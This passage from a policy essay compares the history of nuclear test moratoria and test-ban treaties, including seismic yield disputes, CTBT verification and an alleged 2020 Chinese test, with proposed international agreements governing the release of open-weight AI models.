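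The United States answered with a small underground test on 15 September, but it wasn't ready for a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. It conducted 96 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. President John F. Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

The nuclear testing moratorium lasted almost three years, so an unverified pledge isn't worthless. But one side could secretly prepare to resume testing, and the side that prepared first gained a lead of several months. A developer can upload finished weights on the day it changes its mind, and a rival that has withheld a similar model can respond within hours. So the first developer to break a release pledge would gain a shorter lead than the Soviet Union did, but defenders would get less warning.

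The vague terms also made it possible to dispute whether anyone had broken a promise. Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking its promise, although his predecessor, Eisenhower, had declared 20 months earlier that the United States was free to test. Anthropic's critics and defenders argued similarly over whether it had broken its promise to pause.

A later moratorium has lasted far longer. Russia, Britain and the United States have announced no nuclear explosions since the early 1990s, and France and China none since 1996. The American pause began with an October 1992 law, which stopped a nearly ready joint American and British test called Icecap, according to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*. The law could stop the test so late because Congress had authority over the people who would have carried it out.

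Keeping this second moratorium has required fairly little sacrifice. The United States had data from more than 1,000 explosions by 1992, and its scientists can check old warheads with computer models and laboratory experiments. The moratorium's long duration is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if restraint meant losing its best customers.

### Banning the tests that everyone could see

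Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to ban all nuclear tests in 1962 and 1963 but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, as the Arms Control Association recounts. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The inspections were needed mainly to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so the two leaders left underground tests out and banned the tests they could detect from a distance.

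The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had provoked protests around the world. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) points out that the treaty did not stop the development of new weapons, because its members moved their tests underground. France and China did not join, and they continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

An agreement on open weights could displace releases in a similar way. If it forbids publishing a dangerous model on a public site, a developer might instead send the weights to 2,000 "trusted partners" and call this controlled access. If each partner had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 86%. The agreement should therefore forbid publication and also limit how many outside organisations may hold a copy of a withheld model.

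### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing underground up to a yield of 150 kilotons. Neither could measure the yield of the other's explosions directly, so each estimated it from how much the ground shook thousands of kilometres away. They spent much of the next fifteen years arguing about the estimates.

Seismologists describe a distant explosion by its magnitude, *m*, which rises with the logarithm of its yield in kilotons, *Y*. Two widely used relations for explosions in hard rock are

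*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* for the Nevada test site, and

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan.

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk because the geology differs. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk passes it on.

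Now suppose that American instruments record a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.0. An analyst who uses the Nevada relation gets

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.57, so *Y* ≈ 370 kilotons,

which is nearly two and a half times the limit. The Semipalatinsk relation gives

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ 2.07, so *Y* ≈ 117 kilotons,

which is legal.

American analysts knew that the sites differed and made a correction, but many seismologists outside the government thought it was too small. Small errors mattered because a change of 0.1 in magnitude changes the yield estimate for Semipalatinsk by more than a third. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Arguments about cheating stalled the treaty in the Senate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles.

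The Americans had worked out the Nevada relation from explosions whose yields they knew. They had no such explosion at Semipalatinsk until 1988, when the two governments let each other's scientists measure one test at each site. The Americans ran a cable down a hole close to the Soviet bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and the Americans calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened.

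Both governments had agreed to test explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons. Distant instruments measured the Soviet test at a magnitude of about 6.0. That fitted the Semipalatinsk relation between magnitude and yield well, and it showed that using the Nevada relation for Soviet tests could give badly wrong yield estimates.

The experiment didn't settle everything, because a single explosion gives one point on a line and can't establish its slope. Soviet scientists also published the yields of dozens of older tests, and relations between the two governments were improving anyway. In 1990 the governments agreed on a protocol for measuring each other's larger tests on site, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after they signed it.

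The parties to the treaty also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. That was sensible for explosions, since a 160-kiloton test does little more harm than a 150-kiloton one and is then over. But a model that is slightly too dangerous stays in circulation, so a release agreement has to allow for error before publication, with a safety margin below the threshold.

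### How the CTBT is meant to catch a small test

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size, even for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. Its text doesn't define an explosion, but the negotiators agreed that the term meant "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind", according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts. In a supercritical reaction, more atoms split in each generation than in the one before. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, explains that the treaty allows experiments that stay below this point but bans hydronuclear tests, which go slightly above it and release a little energy.

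A network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories detects signs of nuclear tests. Seismometers pick up shaking, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, other sensors detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and filters collect radioactive particles and gases. Floyd (2026), who runs the organisation that operates the network, states in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* that it can detect any test with a yield of about 500 tonnes or more, which is 2–3% of the yields at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

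Stations also register many smaller events, but their data are often not enough to identify the cause. For those cases, the treaty provides for consultations between governments and for on-site inspections. A member state that suspects a test can request an inspection, and the treaty's 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide. At least 30 council members must vote in favour, a compromise between a simple majority of 26 and the two-thirds majority that China wanted. Abstentions have the same effect as votes against, so 22 abstentions can block an inspection.

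The short deadline helps inspectors because some of the evidence disappears. Argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground explosion produces in the surrounding rock, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. An open-weight model leaves much better evidence, because anyone can still test the exact files years after the developer released them.

Countries set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the 50 years after 1945, but they have announced fewer than a dozen in the 30 years since the CTBT opened for signature. Floyd credits verification with this fall. The treaty's monitoring network probably contributed, but the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by 1992, before the network existed, and the end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for that.

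### Forty-four states, each with a veto

No country can yet request an inspection, because the CTBT is not in force. It takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

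The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific states ratify it. Even if each had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them did would be only about 41%.

The conference that drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty worked by consensus, so India's objection was enough to block agreement in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the text still allowed India, or any one of 43 other states, to keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it.

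The rule had some justification. A ban that bound Belgium but not China or the United States would have done little to prevent tests, and if the treaty had taken effect without China, inspectors would still have had no right to enter the country. But the drafters applied the rule to every part of the treaty, including parts that would have been useful with fewer members.

Parts of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) work even though it has not taken effect. Signatories began building its monitoring network without waiting, and signing already obliges a country not to undermine the treaty's purpose. The treaty has 187 signatories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

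North Korea, which has not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's monitoring network detected every test, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea kept testing until it had a weapon of well over 100 kilotons. The American strategist Fred Iklé had warned in 1961 that detecting a violation matters little if the country responsible still gains from it.

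### The suspected Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026 an American under secretary of state accused China of secret nuclear testing. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, dated a test to 22 June 2020 and said that China had also prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. DiNanno added that China had hidden its activities by "decoupling".

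In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits in close contact with the rock. The NNSA (2026), the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, explains that in a decoupled test the bomb explodes inside a large chamber, which muffles the shock. Distant instruments then record a much smaller explosion than the one that took place.

American officials put the event's magnitude at 2.75, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Suppose that the rock at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, carries waves about as well as the rock at Semipalatinsk, and that the same relation holds for very small explosions. The yield of an ordinary test would then be

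10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 0.005 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes.

A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, estimated that decoupling in rock makes a test look 20 to 40 times smaller. The real yield could therefore have been between 100 and 200 tonnes. In a salt dome, where one experiment reduced the apparent yield 70-fold, it could have been nearly 400 tonnes. The event could also have been a small earthquake rather than a test.

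Nobody outside the American government has been able to say which. In an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), Ambassador Li Song cited Floyd's initial statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, but that its data alone could not establish their cause.

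NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal from the region. Its wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. No other government had confirmed it by mid-February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

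A test this small would not have helped China much. According to the National Academies' report, explosions below 100 tonnes can help with safety tests and simple, low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help improve some designs. A country cannot use them to test a large modern warhead at full power. The CTBT's monitoring can therefore be useful even if it misses some tests, as long as those are not the ones that matter most.

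### American threats to resume testing

Three months before the accusation, on 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Trump gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy does the testing. It was unclear what he meant, and some people thought he meant missile tests.

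DiNanno later said that "equal basis" referred to secret tests by Russia and China. Both countries deny carrying out any, and China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume testing. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* cites a CNN report that the energy secretary and the head of the NNSA did not think resuming tests was feasible.

The United States does not appear to have set off a nuclear explosion since. At a UN meeting on 31 August 2026, disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu still described a resumption of testing as a danger to avoid, and warned that one country's test could provoke others (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests. The Straits Times' report on the experiment, *US says it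 conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), repeated China's earlier denial.

American and Chinese officials have also quietly discussed China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October, CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised (as relayed in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) added that the talks were informal and had also touched on test sites.

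China's foreign ministry then denied that it was discussing any exchange of visits, according to Feshchuk (2026) on the Russian state news site Vesti. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That agreement is far more general than a promise about tests. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted that the CTBT was still not in force on the thirtieth anniversary of its signing.

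### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear test does not give anyone else a bomb. India's scientists learned something from their 1998 tests, but criminal groups could not obtain the device as a result. Publishing a model's weights makes the model available to everyone at once. In that respect, it is more like publishing a weapon's design, or selling the weapon, than like testing it.

The difference affects how much a late response can achieve. Suppose a country needs six tests to develop a weapon, and each does one unit of harm. If other countries detect the first test and have a 50% chance of preventing the remaining five, they avert an expected 2.5 of the 6 units, or 42%. Now suppose a developer would publish six dangerous models, and the first does 90% of the total harm. The same response after the first release would avert an expected 5% of the harm.

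Governments also get more warning of a nuclear test than of a model release. Workers have to drill shafts or tunnels and lay cables, often in view of satellites. In 1995 American officials saw such preparations in India and persuaded its government to hold off. India hid its work better in 1998, and the Americans missed it. Satellites can't see a developer preparing to upload a file. Developers have often added support for a coming model to public software a few days early, but a developer that wanted to surprise everyone could easily avoid this. Outsiders can't count on noticing the preparations, so an agreement has to require developers to give notice of a release.

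The nuclear test bans didn't have to deal with breaches by individuals, because nobody can set off a nuclear test alone. But one engineer with access to a model's weights could publish them. That person might be a thief, or an employee who believes the company is wrong to withhold the model.

Firms are easier to control than states in one important respect, because a developer has to obey the courts of its own country. No court could order the Soviet Union to stop testing. This advantage disappears if that country's government wants the model published. The dispute is then between states, and other governments can use only the kinds of pressure they have used on North Korea.

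Dangerous ability is also much harder to measure than an explosion's yield because, unlike yield, a model's score depends partly on how the testers work. The superpowers argued for over a decade about yield, even though it is a single physical quantity and they had good instruments and a clear limit. Testers of AI models probably won't agree any sooner.

Finally, hardly anyone outside a weapons programme gains from a nuclear test, and fallout from the early tests reached people everywhere, so it was easy to build public support for a ban. Open weights, by contrast, have many users, so many voters would see withholding a model as a loss, and they might never see the harm this prevented.

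### What carries over

The 1988 experiment is probably the most useful precedent, and AI testers could copy it for very little money. The Soviet Union had to let American scientists into a secret test site, whereas testing institutes in rival countries can each download the same open-weight model, remove its safeguards and measure its abilities. If the British institute scored the model at 62% on hacking and a Chinese one scored it at 48%, they could compare methods and find out why their scores differed before they had to argue about a model awaiting release.

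The institutes would have to repeat the comparison often. Unlike the rock under Semipalatinsk, which stayed the same from one test to the next, AI models change, and a method that draws out everything one model can do may work badly on its successor. The institutes could use several models from different developers and repeat the comparison whenever a much stronger one appeared. British and American testers have already assessed Kimi K3 jointly, so the practical obstacles can't be very great, but including a Chinese institute would be a more important advance.

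The CTBT's network is a good reason to start such work before an agreement is complete. Different duties need different numbers of members. Two institutes are enough to compare tests, and a few developers can share reports, but a duty to withhold weights may achieve little until nearly all the leading open-weight developers have accepted it. Each part of an agreement could take effect once it has enough members, so that a developer's refusal to withhold weights would not delay the testing.

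The history of the partial ban supports starting with what the parties can already verify. For open weights, they can easily check whether a developer gave notice, delivered the right files to testers and waited until the agreed date. They could commit to those steps now and add thresholds for biology or hacking capabilities as their measurements improve. The risk is that they would never add the thresholds. After the partial ban of 1963, governments took 33 years to agree on the text of a complete ban.

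Trump's "equal basis" order shows a danger of letting members respond to a breach they have not proved. If the United States resumed testing because of a magnitude-2.75 event that might have been an earthquake, Russia and China could cite the American explosions, which nobody would doubt, to justify their own. Similarly, a developer in a release agreement might claim that a rival had secretly passed its weights to hundreds of partners, and publish a dangerous model in response. Members should therefore be allowed to respond only after a panel has examined the evidence and found a breach, so that the accuser's weights are still private if the panel finds the accusation false.
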